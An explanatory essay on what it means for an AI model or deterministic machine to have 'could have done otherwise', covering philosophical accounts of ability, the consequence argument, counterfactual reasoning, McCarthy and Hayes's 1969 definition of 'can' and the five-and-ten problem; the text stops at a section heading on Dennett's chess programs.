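# What it means for an AI system to have been able to act otherwise

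## What "could have done otherwise" means

Someone who says "the model could have answered differently" is attributing to the model an ability it did not use. People often say the same about each other, usually when assigning blame, and philosophers have argued for centuries over what makes such claims true. AI models add a difficulty because a trained model is a fixed mathematical function that gives one result for each input, so it is not obvious that any other answer was ever possible.

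Whether a model "could have done otherwise" depends on what the speaker allows to vary. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a tomato is a fruit, and it replies "yes". If everything must stay the same, including the random numbers, the claim that it could have said "no" is false, because running the model again would produce "yes" again. If the random numbers can change, the model may say "no", so the claim is true. The claim is also true if the question can change a little, say by mentioning fruit salad, but it then concerns a different question from the one the user asked. If the training can change too, the claim is true of nearly any model and any answer, so it conveys almost no information.

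### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a very long formula containing many numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they then stay put. Given a text, the formula yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the same text and weights yield the same scores. (On real hardware, adding the same numbers in a different order can round them differently, so two supposedly identical runs sometimes drift apart. That is a physical difference between the runs, and the example here ignores it.)

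Software then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Say that only two tokens matter, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at temperature 2 they are 62% and 38%. A low temperature favours the leader and a high one evens things out.

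The last step is to pick a token. The software can always take the most probable one, so "no" never appears, or it can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure, so one different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. The random numbers usually come from a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A seed that leads to a draw of 0.40, which is below 0.73, gives "yes", while one that leads to a draw of 0.90 gives "no".

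Even a sampled answer is the output of a fixed function if its inputs include the random seed and temperature. Many models that score or classify don't sample; they only apply a fixed function and a cut-off.

### What sort of thing an ability is

Philosophers who write about "can" usually begin with ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines as a power that relates an agent to an action. An agent can have an ability without using it, as when a person who is able to stand stays seated. A glass is not an agent, so on this definition it has dispositions, such as fragility, but no abilities.

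Whether a model is an agent is disputed, and ordinary speech does not settle it. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, collects sentences in which people say "able to" of a particle detector, an enzyme and a warm atmosphere, and argues that an account of such words should fit these uses too. It seems reasonable to apply the accounts of ability to a model and see where they fit poorly, which is mostly where they use the word "try".

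A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because she is in a position to do it here and now and nothing stands in her way. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability, since she is still competent to serve. Blame often depends on which of these abilities a person has. Kittle borrows a case from the philosopher Ann Whittle in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, sits bound to a chair while a child drowns. Ben still has the general ability to swim, but that is no ground for blaming him for not saving the child.

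The other distinction concerns control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, in the thin sense that she did it. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability, and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. How much control it requires is contested. A chatbot that says "no" because the draw happened to be 0.90 has shown a simple ability to say "no", but this alone does not show an intentional ability.

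### The conditional analysis

The best-known account of ability goes back to David Hume in 1748, and G. E. Moore gave it a modern form in 1912. In its usual version:

*S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.*

According to the conditional analysis, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she tried. This gets most everyday cases right. A person reading at a desk can get a cup of tea because she would get one if she tried, but she can't get to Jupiter because she would fail if she tried. The analysis also explains ability without using the word "can". It allows people to have abilities they don't use, even if earlier causes determine everything that happens, which is why it appealed to Hume and Moore.

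The conditional analysis, which says that being able to do something means that you would do it if you chose or tried to, is almost certainly false. In Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample, a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, is offered a bowl of them and takes none. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, because his arm works normally. But he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) discusses a starker case. Betty is in a coma and cannot raise her arm, yet it is true that she would raise it if she tried, because she would be trying only if she were not in a coma.

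Attempts to repair this analysis have had little success. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's man, with his aversion to red sweets, cannot form the desire either. In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that an agent is able to do something if she would do it by trying some "practically available" action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this doesn't explain why taking a red sweet is practically available to most people but not to Lehrer's man, which was the original problem.

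The analysis also fails in the other direction. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability to make it. A defender can answer that the analysis covers only specific ability, which the golfer lacked on this occasion while keeping her general ability. But as Vetter and Jaster point out, a specific ability then becomes incompatible with failure. If somebody reaches for a coin and it slips from her fingers, it follows that she was not able to pick it up.

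A further problem is that nobody has said what would count as a model trying. In practice, people replace "if it tried" with "if the user asked it to". That changes the subject a little, from the agent's will to somebody else's request, but it at least gives a testable conditional.

### The dispositional account

In the 2000s Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara argued that the fault lay with conditionals and not with the idea behind the analysis. Conditionals fail even for a wine glass. Take a crystal glass that would turn to steel the moment before anything struck it. It is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Or take a glass packed in styrofoam, which is also fragile and also would not break. If "would break if struck" is a bad definition of fragility, then its failure as a pattern for ability should surprise nobody, and one can define ability by way of dispositions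 directly. Fara's version is:

*S has the ability to A in circumstances C if and only if she has the disposition to A when, in circumstances C, she tries to A.*

The golfer is no longer a problem, because she keeps the disposition to sink such putts even though something stopped her from exercising it this time, just as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. The man with the aversion is a harder case. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to a condition it cannot be in. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to the wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped, because no one can drop it. Randolph Clarke objected in 2009 that this makes the ball's bounciness depend on the nail, when bounciness seems to be a property of the rubber.

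Clarke's main objection concerns what is up to a person, which was the subject of the debate about freedom. Suppose something would stop her from acting if she tried, and neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to her. She may well keep the general competence, but it is not up to her whether she uses it. Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* (2010), written without knowledge of Clarke's paper, reached many of the same conclusions. Dispositionalists can fairly reply that their account covers only general ability, but this concedes most of what Clarke wanted. Vetter and Jaster add that a disposition can persist in a mechanism that never receives any input, whereas someone with an ability, in one important sense of the word, must be able to start the action herself.

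These objections hit hard where human freedom is concerned. I̶t is less clear that they matter for a model's competence.

A user or program always supplies a model's first input, and when people say a model can translate Finnish, they do not mean that it can decide to do so.

### The modal analysis and the success view

Logicians and linguists came at "can" from another side. For them it expresses possibility, and they describe possibilities as possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. The modal analysis is then:

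*S has the ability to A if and only if S does A at some world (or set of worlds) satisfying condition C.*

This is a template whose meaning depends on C. Requiring the worlds to share the actual past and the laws of nature leaves very little open. Christian List requires them to share only the facts about the agent's beliefs and goals, and a later section tests this proposal on a chess program. David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer developed the view that the context of the conversation determines C. If a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, "Jane can ride her bike" is true in a conversation about her skills but false in one about how she will get home tonight. The conditional analysis is arguably a special case, in which C picks out the world most like ours where the agent tries.

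In 1975 Anthony Kenny objected that, with a pack of cards face down, he can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. Suppose ability requires only one suitable world where he succeeds. In a suitable world where he picks a red-or-black card, the card has some colour, say red. He has then picked a red card in a suitable world, so the analysis wrongly implies that he has the ability to pick red. Kenny's other example, a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime, also shows that one success in one world isn't enough for ability.

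Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, takes the natural next step and counts worlds, or more exactly situations, since a single world can contain many attempts:

*S has the ability to A if and only if, of all the relevant possible situations where S intends to A, S does A in a large enough proportion.*

Jaster calls this the success view. The proportion is the agent's modal success rate. Her track record covers only her actual attempts, so it is only evidence about that rate. Context determines which situations are relevant, and therefore how general or specific the ability is. The player's ability is general if we hold fixed only her training, and specific if we also hold fixed tonight's broken leg.

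This account is the easiest to apply to a model, because a model can be run thousands of times from the same starting point. Jaster also extends it to abilities that involve no intention, by replacing the intention with a trigger, something the behaviour can successfully respond to. At temperature 1, the model answers "no" in 27% of draws when the user asks whether a tomato is a fruit. Those answers don't count as successes, because the user didn't ask for a "no". To find out whether the model has the ability to give the cook's answer, one would have to ask for that answer repeatedly and count how often the model gives it. A short record can mislead here too, because with these probabilities ten runs in a row will all give "yes" about 4% of the time. Jaster leaves it to context how high the proportion of successes must be, which will be a problem whenever a decision depends on the verdict.

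### Determinism and the consequence argument

Everything so far would matter less if determinism implied that nobody can ever do anything except what they do. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with the laws governing it, fixes all its later states. In the free will debate, the system is the whole world. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this.

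The most influential argument on the incompatibilist side is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither of those is up to us, so what follows from them is not up to us either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out his formal version. Let □*p* mean that *p* is logically necessary, and let N*p* mean that *p* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about it. There are two rules:

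- Alpha: from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- Beta: from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Let *H* describe the state of the world before there were any agents, *L* the laws of nature, and *P* any truth, for instance that a certain man kept his hand down during a vote.

1. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*), by determinism
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)), from 1
3. N(*H* → (*L* → *P*)), from 2 by Alpha
4. N*H*, because the past is fixed
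5. N(*L* → *P*), from 3 and 4 by Beta
6. N*L*, because the laws are fixed
7. N*P*, from 5 and 6 by Beta

The argument depends on Beta, in which Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in 1996. Beta can look sound because it fits cases like this one: if no one has a choice about the sun exploding, or about the fact that an explosion would end life on earth, then no one has a choice about life ending. The counterexample is a fair coin that nobody tossed, though somebody could have. No one had a choice about its not landing heads or about its not landing tails, since no one can make a coin land a particular way. Beta then implies that no one had a choice about its landing neither way, but somebody did, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the point and repaired the argument by changing N*p* to mean that no one can do anything such that, if she did it, *p* might be false.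 The coin is not a counterexample to that version.

The main compatibilist reply is Lewis's, from 1981. Suppose determinism is true and the man with his hand down was able to raise it. If he had raised it, the past or the laws would have been different. That sounds like a magical power, but Lewis separates two claims:

- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
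- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, he would thereby have *caused* the past or the laws to be different.

Only the second is incredible, and the compatibilist needs only the first, so I think the argument is not a proof.

It does not make the first claim easy to believe, and incompatibilists can still insist that people are able to do only what the actual past and laws allow.

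Lewis's distinction is easy to see in a model, where the weights correspond to the laws, and the input and seed correspond to the past. Together these determine the output, so if the model had said "no", the weights, the input or the seed would have been different. This does not imply that the model would have changed its own weights by saying "no".

Adding chance doesn't obviously help either. Compatibilists have long objected that a person would have no more control over an undetermined choice than over the spin of a roulette wheel inside her brain. Random sampling in a chatbot is much like that wheel. It makes other answers possible but gives the model no control over which one comes out.

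### Responsibility without alternatives

The consequence argument matters for responsibility because of the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that an agent is responsible for an act only if it could have done otherwise. Together, they imply that if determinism is true, no one is responsible for anything. Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle in 1969 with cases discussed below with the coding agent. Even the principle's defenders have to say which ability it requires, because an agent that lacks the specific ability to do otherwise may still have the general one.

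John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave up the principle, at least for actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they locate control in the process that actually led to the act. As *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains, they call this guidance control and hold that it is compatible with determinism. It requires that the process be the agent's own and respond to reasons. A decision process is reasons-responsive if it gives different results when the relevant reasons differ. This can be tested by changing the reasons while keeping the kind of process fixed.

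On the weakest standard, an agent is responsive to reasons if at least one possible good reason would have led it to act differently. Even a thief who would be deterred by a fine of exactly a thousand dollars, but not by one of two thousand, meets this standard. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require moderate responsiveness: the process must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and must be capable of acting on at least some of them. This does not require that the agent could have done otherwise given the actual reasons. The test suits a fixed function fairly well, since it varies the input and leaves the function unchanged. This leaves open whether a model's process is ever "its own" in the sense they intend.

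### Two readings of "would have"

Most of these accounts lean on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. There are two main ways to work out whether one is true, and a case with two variables is enough to compare them. Let *Q* be the topic of the user's question, either plants or cooking, and let *A* be the model's answer. The software always takes the top token, so there is no draw, and the function is simple: *A* is "yes" if *Q* is plants, and "no" if *Q* is cooking. In fact the user asked about plants and the answer was "yes". Now consider: *if the question had been about cooking, the answer would have been "no".*

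On the closest-world reading, which Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed, the sentence is true if the answer is "no" in all the worlds most like ours where the question is about cooking. But a world where the user asks about cooking and a hardware glitch turns the "no" into a "yes" might seem closer to ours than a world without the glitch, because its answer matches the real one. The sentence would then be false. Kit Fine raised this problem in 1975 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) retells. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world where the button short-circuits looks much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large breaches of natural law matters most, then keeping as large a region as possible in perfect match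 with the actual world, then avoiding small breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The glitch requires an extra breach and produces only approximate resemblance, because the logs would still show a question about cooking, so the sentence is true on Lewis's ranking.

The causal-model reading, which comes from Judea Pearl among others, does not use similarity. A causal model is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on others. To evaluate the sentence, we set *Q* to cooking by hand, disconnect it from whatever normally determines it, keep the other equation unchanged, and compute *A*, which gives "no". Setting a variable this way is called an intervention.

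The two readings agree so far, but they disagree about the reversed sentence, *if the answer had been "no", the question would have been about cooking*. An intervention on *A* cuts its link to *Q*, so the question is still about plants and the sentence is false. Lewis's ranking gives the same verdict, since it keeps the past as it was and allows a small breach just before the answer. But someone who holds the function fixed will say that the sentence is obviously true, because only a question about cooking could have produced a "no". Philosophers call this backtracking, and engineers often reason this way about a fault. We can therefore imagine the model answering otherwise either by changing the machine at the moment of the answer or by changing its input.

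Lewis's account and causal models also differ in how they handle chance. Suppose someone declines to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds true, but it is true only if the coin still lands heads in the imagined case, and Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such examples. In a causal model, the coin still lands heads because the bet does not influence it. The random seed used in sampling is like the coin. Anyone asking how a sampled model would have answered a different question has to decide whether to keep the same seed, because the answer may depend on it.

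It is hard to say what the equations in a causal model mean. If each equation only summarizes counterfactuals, it cannot explain them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Pearl and others take the equations to describe a system's basic mechanisms. For most of the world that is a substantial assumption, because nobody has the equations. But anyone who holds a trained model's weights has its equations, and can change the input and run the function. The counterfactual explanations that lenders might give to refused applicants depend on being able to do this.

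## A 1969 definition of what a deterministic machine can do

One way to find out what a model could have done is to change its input and run it again. An older method, which the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes described in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), keeps the input the same and changes the output. They wanted a program that decides what to do by comparing the results of the actions it can take. Such a program is deterministic, so it will take only one of those actions. They therefore needed an exact sense of "can" in which a deterministic program has several alternatives.

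### Cutting the wires

McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a set of parts joined by signal lines. Each part is a finite automaton, a device that is in one state at each tick of a clock. Its next state depends only on its current state and the signals reaching it, and the signals it sends depend only on its current state. The starting states therefore determine everything that happens later.

To find out what a part *p* can bring about, disconnect all the lines coming out of *p* and treat the loose ends as inputs that we may set as we like. Then:

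*can(p, π, s) holds if and only if some sequence of signals on those loose ends, starting from situation s, eventually puts the system in a state where condition π is true.*

The rule that normally produces *p*'s signals plays no role in this. Their example has three parts, whose states *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub> are whole numbers from zero upwards:

- *a*<sub>1</sub>(*t*+1) = *a*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *s*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)
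- *a*<sub>2</sub>(*t*+1) = *a*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + *s*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + 2*s*<sub>3</sub>(*t*)
- *a*<sub>3</sub>(*t*+1) = 0 if *a*<sub>3</sub>(*t*) = 0, and otherwise *a*<sub>3</sub>(*t*) + 1
- *s*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) = 2 if *a*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) = 0, and otherwise 1
- *s*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = 1
- *s*<sub>3</sub>(*t*) = 0 if *a*<sub>3</sub>(*t*) = 0, and otherwise 1

All three parts start in state 0. Part 3 stays there, so it always sends 0. Part 1 sends 2 at time 0, so part 2 moves to state 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. By then part 1 is in state 1, and it sends 1 from then on, so part 2's state rises by one at each tick. Part 2 therefore goes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1.

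Part 1 could have put part 2 in state 1. If we disconnect *s*<sub>1</sub> and feed in a 1 at time 0 instead of the 2, part 2 moves to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

Part 3 could not. Disconnect *s*<sub>3</sub> and feed in anything at all. Part 1 is still connected and still sends its 2 at time 0, so part 2 is in state 2 or higher at time 1. No signal is negative, so it never comes back down. (McCarthy (2000), who goes through the example again in a paper on free will for robots, at one point gives part 2's state at time 1 as 1, which is a slip for 2.)

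Part 1 was always going to send a 2, but the definition still counts it as able to send a 1. McCarthy describes this as "I can, but I won't", a phrase he credits to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

The definition needs an addition if signals also arrive from outside the system. Suppose a door has a keypad that allows one try, and a screen beside it shows today's code. No fixed sequence of key presses works for every possible code, so in one sense a robot at the door cannot open it. In another sense it can, because some machine in the robot's place would read the screen and press the right keys. McCarthy and Hayes defined both senses and did not know which was preferable. By 2000 McCarthy thought both would be useful.

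### Where to make the cut

In both senses, what a part can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. If we replaced part 1 with a block that can only send a 2, then under the definition, the block could still do everything part 1 could. If we draw a language model's boundary at the tokens it emits, the definition absurdly implies that an untrained model with random weights can translate a Finnish novel, because some sequence of tokens is the translation.

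McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive, and they fix it by moving the cut inwards. Cutting at a person's joints works for asking whether she can fit through a hole, but it also implies that she can jump over a building or run at top speed for an hour, since some sequence of joint movements would do it. If the cut is where nerve signals reach the muscles, the limits of her muscles count, so she can't do these things. She can still ride a unicycle, even if she has never tried, because the right nerve signals would keep her upright.

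They then imagine an "organ of will", which makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the knowledge. If the person is divided this way, a man cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because deciding to dial it does not give him the digits, but he can if someone reads it out to him. McCarthy later accepted that nobody can define this organ precisely and that it probably doesn't correspond to any particular part of the brain, but he thought it a useful approximation.

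This last cut is close to the conditional analysis, since we feed in a decision and see whether the act follows. It gives the right answer about Kenny's pack of cards, because deciding to pick a red card does not reveal which cards are red, but the wrong answer about Lehrer's man and the red sweets, because it supplies the decision he is unable to make. McCarthy and Hayes noticed a similar but milder case, in which someone says she can't leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings. None of their cuts makes her statement true.

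If we moved the cut far enough inwards, a person could do only what she actually does, and the word "can" would have no use. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that nobody should look for a single best notion of "can". People use several, sometimes in one sentence, as when someone says that she could quit her job but really can't.

Different choices of cut explain much of the disagreement about what a model could have said. The chatbot that answered "yes" about the tomato could have said "no" if the cut is at the emitted token, even if the software always takes the top token. If the cut is at the random draw, it could have said "no" only if the software samples. Two people who agree on every fact about the model may therefore still disagree about whether it could have said "no".

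### The cut and Pearl's interventions

Cutting a part's output is nearly the same operation as intervening in a causal model. An intervention sets one particular value to see what follows, while "can" covers every possible sequence of values. A part can bring about *π* if at least one such series of interventions on its output leads to *π*.

McCarthy and Hayes also used the cut for causes and counterfactuals. To decide whether a match would have lit if I had struck it yesterday, we cut the nerves leading from my head, feed in the signals for striking, and see whether the match lights, which depends on whether it was wet. They wanted programs to use this kind of reasoning to learn from their mistakes. In *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, Hopkins and Pearl later built causal models in the logical language for actions that the 1969 paper introduced.

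Pearl adds a step for cases where we don't know the starting state. He described it in a public review of Costello and McCarthy's *Useful Counterfactuals*. Suppose a captain orders two riflemen to shoot a prisoner, and all we know is that the prisoner is dead. We want to know whether he would be dead if one rifleman had not fired. We first infer from the death that the captain gave the order. Then we disconnect that rifleman from the order and compute the result, which is that the other rifleman still fires and the prisoner still dies. We did not need the inference for the three-part machine, because we knew that every part started at 0.

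Pearl's main complaint was that everybody agrees a counterfactual changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, but it is difficult to say what "the rest" consists of. His own answer is the mechanisms that the equations describe. Costello and McCarthy had proved that their counterfactuals match those of a causal model, but they conceded that the proof doesn't explain where the mechanisms come from.

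### Is one way of dividing the world the right one?

McCarthy and Hayes tried to answer this in 1969. In their example, two Martians watch a meeting. One sees a collection of people, while the other treats all the heads as one part and all the bodies as another. What each part can do depends on the division, so the Martians will disagree about who can do what. McCarthy and Hayes side with the Martian who sees people, because a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads stop interacting with each other but continue to interact with their bodies.

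They back this up with a counting argument. We can lay out the *k* states of a machine with no inputs in a grid of *m* rows and *n* columns. If we call the row the state of one part and the column the state of another, we have described the machine as two interacting parts. Any layout will do, but most require each part to send the other almost its whole state at every tick, and layouts that need only a small signal are rare.

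McCarthy and Hayes thought the exact numbers not worth working out, but they are easy to estimate. Let *m* and *n* be 100, so that *k* is 10,000, and let each part send only a 0 or a 1. Each part needs a table that gives one of 100 next states for each of 200 combinations of state and incoming signal, and another that gives its outgoing signal in each of its 100 states. There are therefore 100<sup>400</sup> × 2<sup>200</sup> possible pairs of parts, or about 10<sup>860</sup>. The number of machines with 10,000 states is at least *k<sup>k</sup>*/*k*!, or about 10<sup>4340</sup>, even if we treat machines as the same when they differ only in the names of their states. So at most about one machine in 10<sup>3480</sup> can be divided into two parts like these.

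McCarthy and Hayes infer that a machine that divides neatly into parts in one way is very unlikely to divide neatly in another. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status".

Neat divisions are rare among machines picked at random, but a machine that we already know divides neatly is not a random pick, and it may divide neatly in more than one way. If three parts exchange only small signals, we can group 1 with 2, 2 with 3, or 1 with 3, and every grouping is neat. Much of the world is like this, with cells inside organs, organs inside people and people inside firms. The joints and the nerves are also two boundaries for the same person. The argument from rarity is a good reason to reject the Martian's grouping of all the heads together, but it doesn't help us choose between joints and nerves.

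In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go much further, arguing that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the observer's choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and what to count as a goal. In one of their examples, a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary can include the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. The agent's best policy can depend on which boundary is chosen. For a chatbot, the boundary determines whether an unlucky random draw counts as something the model did or something that happened to it.

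Abel and colleagues call these choices of boundary arbitrary, but their argument doesn't show that. Many boundaries can be plausible without being equally good, and they leave open what principle should select among them. McCarthy and Hayes's preference for weakly interacting parts is a reasonable candidate, though it will often leave several boundaries to choose from. In practice, the researcher may have to declare one. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) does so, and treats the boundary as part of an experiment's specification.

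### Why a program may treat its options as open

Even if we have settled on a boundary, why should a deterministic program consider what it can do in this sense when it will do only one thing? McCarthy and Hayes reply that the program has not yet computed what it will do, because its output depends on reasoning it has not finished. It is therefore right to consider anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

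The options are open relative to the information the program has. Somebody with a copy of the program and a faster computer could work out the choice before the program makes it. That would not make it a mistake for the program to compare its options, because the comparison produces the choice.

McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) describes the minimal machinery this requires. One stage lists the available actions and the result of each, without settling which will happen. The next stage picks the action with the preferred result. In his example, greedy John can end up with two million dollars or one million and always prefers more money, so he takes the two million. The whole process is deterministic, but it could not run without the list of things John can do.

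Unlike the 1969 definition, this one depends on what is inside the machine. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares possible moves has this simple kind of free will, but one that looks up the same moves in a table does not, even though nobody could tell the two apart by playing them. By the same test, a scoring model that turns a loan application straight into a number has none, and we can't tell whether a chatbot has it just by reading its answers. McCarthy left praise and blame aside because he thought they needed much more structure.

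### A program that can prove what it will do

The 1969 justification assumes that the program doesn't know its choice in advance. The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong when the program can prove things about that choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, presents the problem as follows.

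An agent *A* must take either $5 or $10, and money is all it cares about. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, *U*, which simply pay out whatever amount *A* chooses. The agent follows this procedure:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if *A* takes 5 then *U* pays *x*, and if *A* takes 10 then *U* pays *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
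2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though $5 is never the better choice. To see why, let *P* be the statement "if *A* takes 5 then *U* pays 5, and if *A* takes 10 then *U* pays 0".

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
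2. *U* then pays 5, so what *P* says about taking 5 is true.
3. What *P* says about taking 10 is also true, because the agent doesn't take 10. In the logic that the agent uses, an "if" statement is true whenever its first clause is false.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows all the code involved.
5. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*.
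6. So *P* does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The logic is valid, and *P* is true. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, which is true only because it doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent can still find the proof. According to Benson-Tilsen (2014), the underlying model of an agent that searches for proofs comes from Vladimir Slepnev in 2011, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger.

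Demski and Garrabrant worry that nobody can say in general how a reasoner inside the world should work out what would happen if it acted differently, even when it knows everything about a very simple situation. They don't expect real machines to turn down money like this.

The 1969 definition gets this case right. If we disconnect *A*'s output and feed in 10 instead, *U* pays $10, so *A* was able to get $10 even though it took $5. The agent fails because it reasons about the machine with *A*'s output still connected, where "*A* takes 10" is false. According to the simpler diagnosis in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the agent in effect takes the $5 if it can prove that it will, and such a proof is no reason to take it.

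The obvious fix is to build the cut into the agent's reasoning. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has the agent consider a stand-in that is just like itself except that, in this situation, it simply takes 5 or 10. The spurious proof then disappears. A commenter replied that this is still an intervention, and the post acknowledges that the method can fail when others can read the agent's code. Suppose the agent and another program each choose whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The other program will cooperate only if its cooperation makes the agent cooperate. A stand-in that cooperates regardless doesn't meet this condition, so the agent expects the other program to defect either way, and defects too.

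Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever states such a problem has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". An agent inside the world has to find the hole itself, and there may be more than one. For example, if an exact copy of the agent faces the same choice elsewhere, the copy will choose the same way, but a cut on the agent's output leaves the copy's output unchanged.

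One of the proposals that leave the wires attached makes the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, so that "*A* takes 10" is no longer plainly false. But the agent may then imagine taking an action in the wrong circumstances. If it would turn right only when a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will expect turning right to go badly, and may always turn left for this bad reason.

Another approach is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, the agent wants to be a security guard, and the employer can read its code. The employer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire an agent that steals as a policy. An agent that learns from its random thefts would therefore overestimate how good stealing is.

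A third proposal, "playing chicken with the universe", makes the agent do the opposite of anything it proves it will do. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects using the example of an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. Brain scans might let us prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. Supposing that it chooses 10 would then lead to a contradiction, since it would have to picture 10 as well, and anything follows from a contradiction.

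The agent also cannot simply trust the shortest proof. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, an action yields 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not. The agent takes the action only if it can prove from those axioms that the action yields 10, and such a proof could exist only if the axioms were inconsistent. So there is a proof that taking the action would yield 0, although the axioms are presumably consistent and the action would yield 10. Agents that estimate probabilities instead of searching for proofs have a similar problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how false predictions about an action can persist forever if the agent never tests them by taking the action.

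*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the trouble Löb's theorem causes. These might get rid of the spurious proof, but the agent would still need a correct way to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead makes the method for evaluating counterfactuals an explicit part of the theory and requires all the players to share that method. Game theory usually assumes that if one player acted differently, the others would carry on as before. Under that assumption, each player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting. If the method allows the players' policies to depend on each other, cooperating can be the best response for both players.

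## A chess program that did not castle

McCarthy and Hayes's first definition of "can" leaves out whatever normally produces a machine's output, so under this definition a chess champion and a program that moves at random have the same abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett included that machinery and asked what it would do from slightly different starting points. His example, published with Christopher Taylor in 2002 and reused in his book *Freedom Evolves* (2003), is a pair of chess programs.

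The programs play each other on one computer, game after game. Both are deterministic, but at some points they consult a pseudo-random number generator, so the games vary. The generator produces the same digits after every restart. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes a description of what would happen if someone switched the computer off and ran the programs again: "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out".

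Suppose the program playing White loses the twelfth game, and a spectator says that it could have castled on move nine. (Castling moves the king towards a corner and puts a rook on its other side, usually to protect the king.) The move was legal, but the program didn't make it. What is the spectator claiming?

### Replaying the game and varying it

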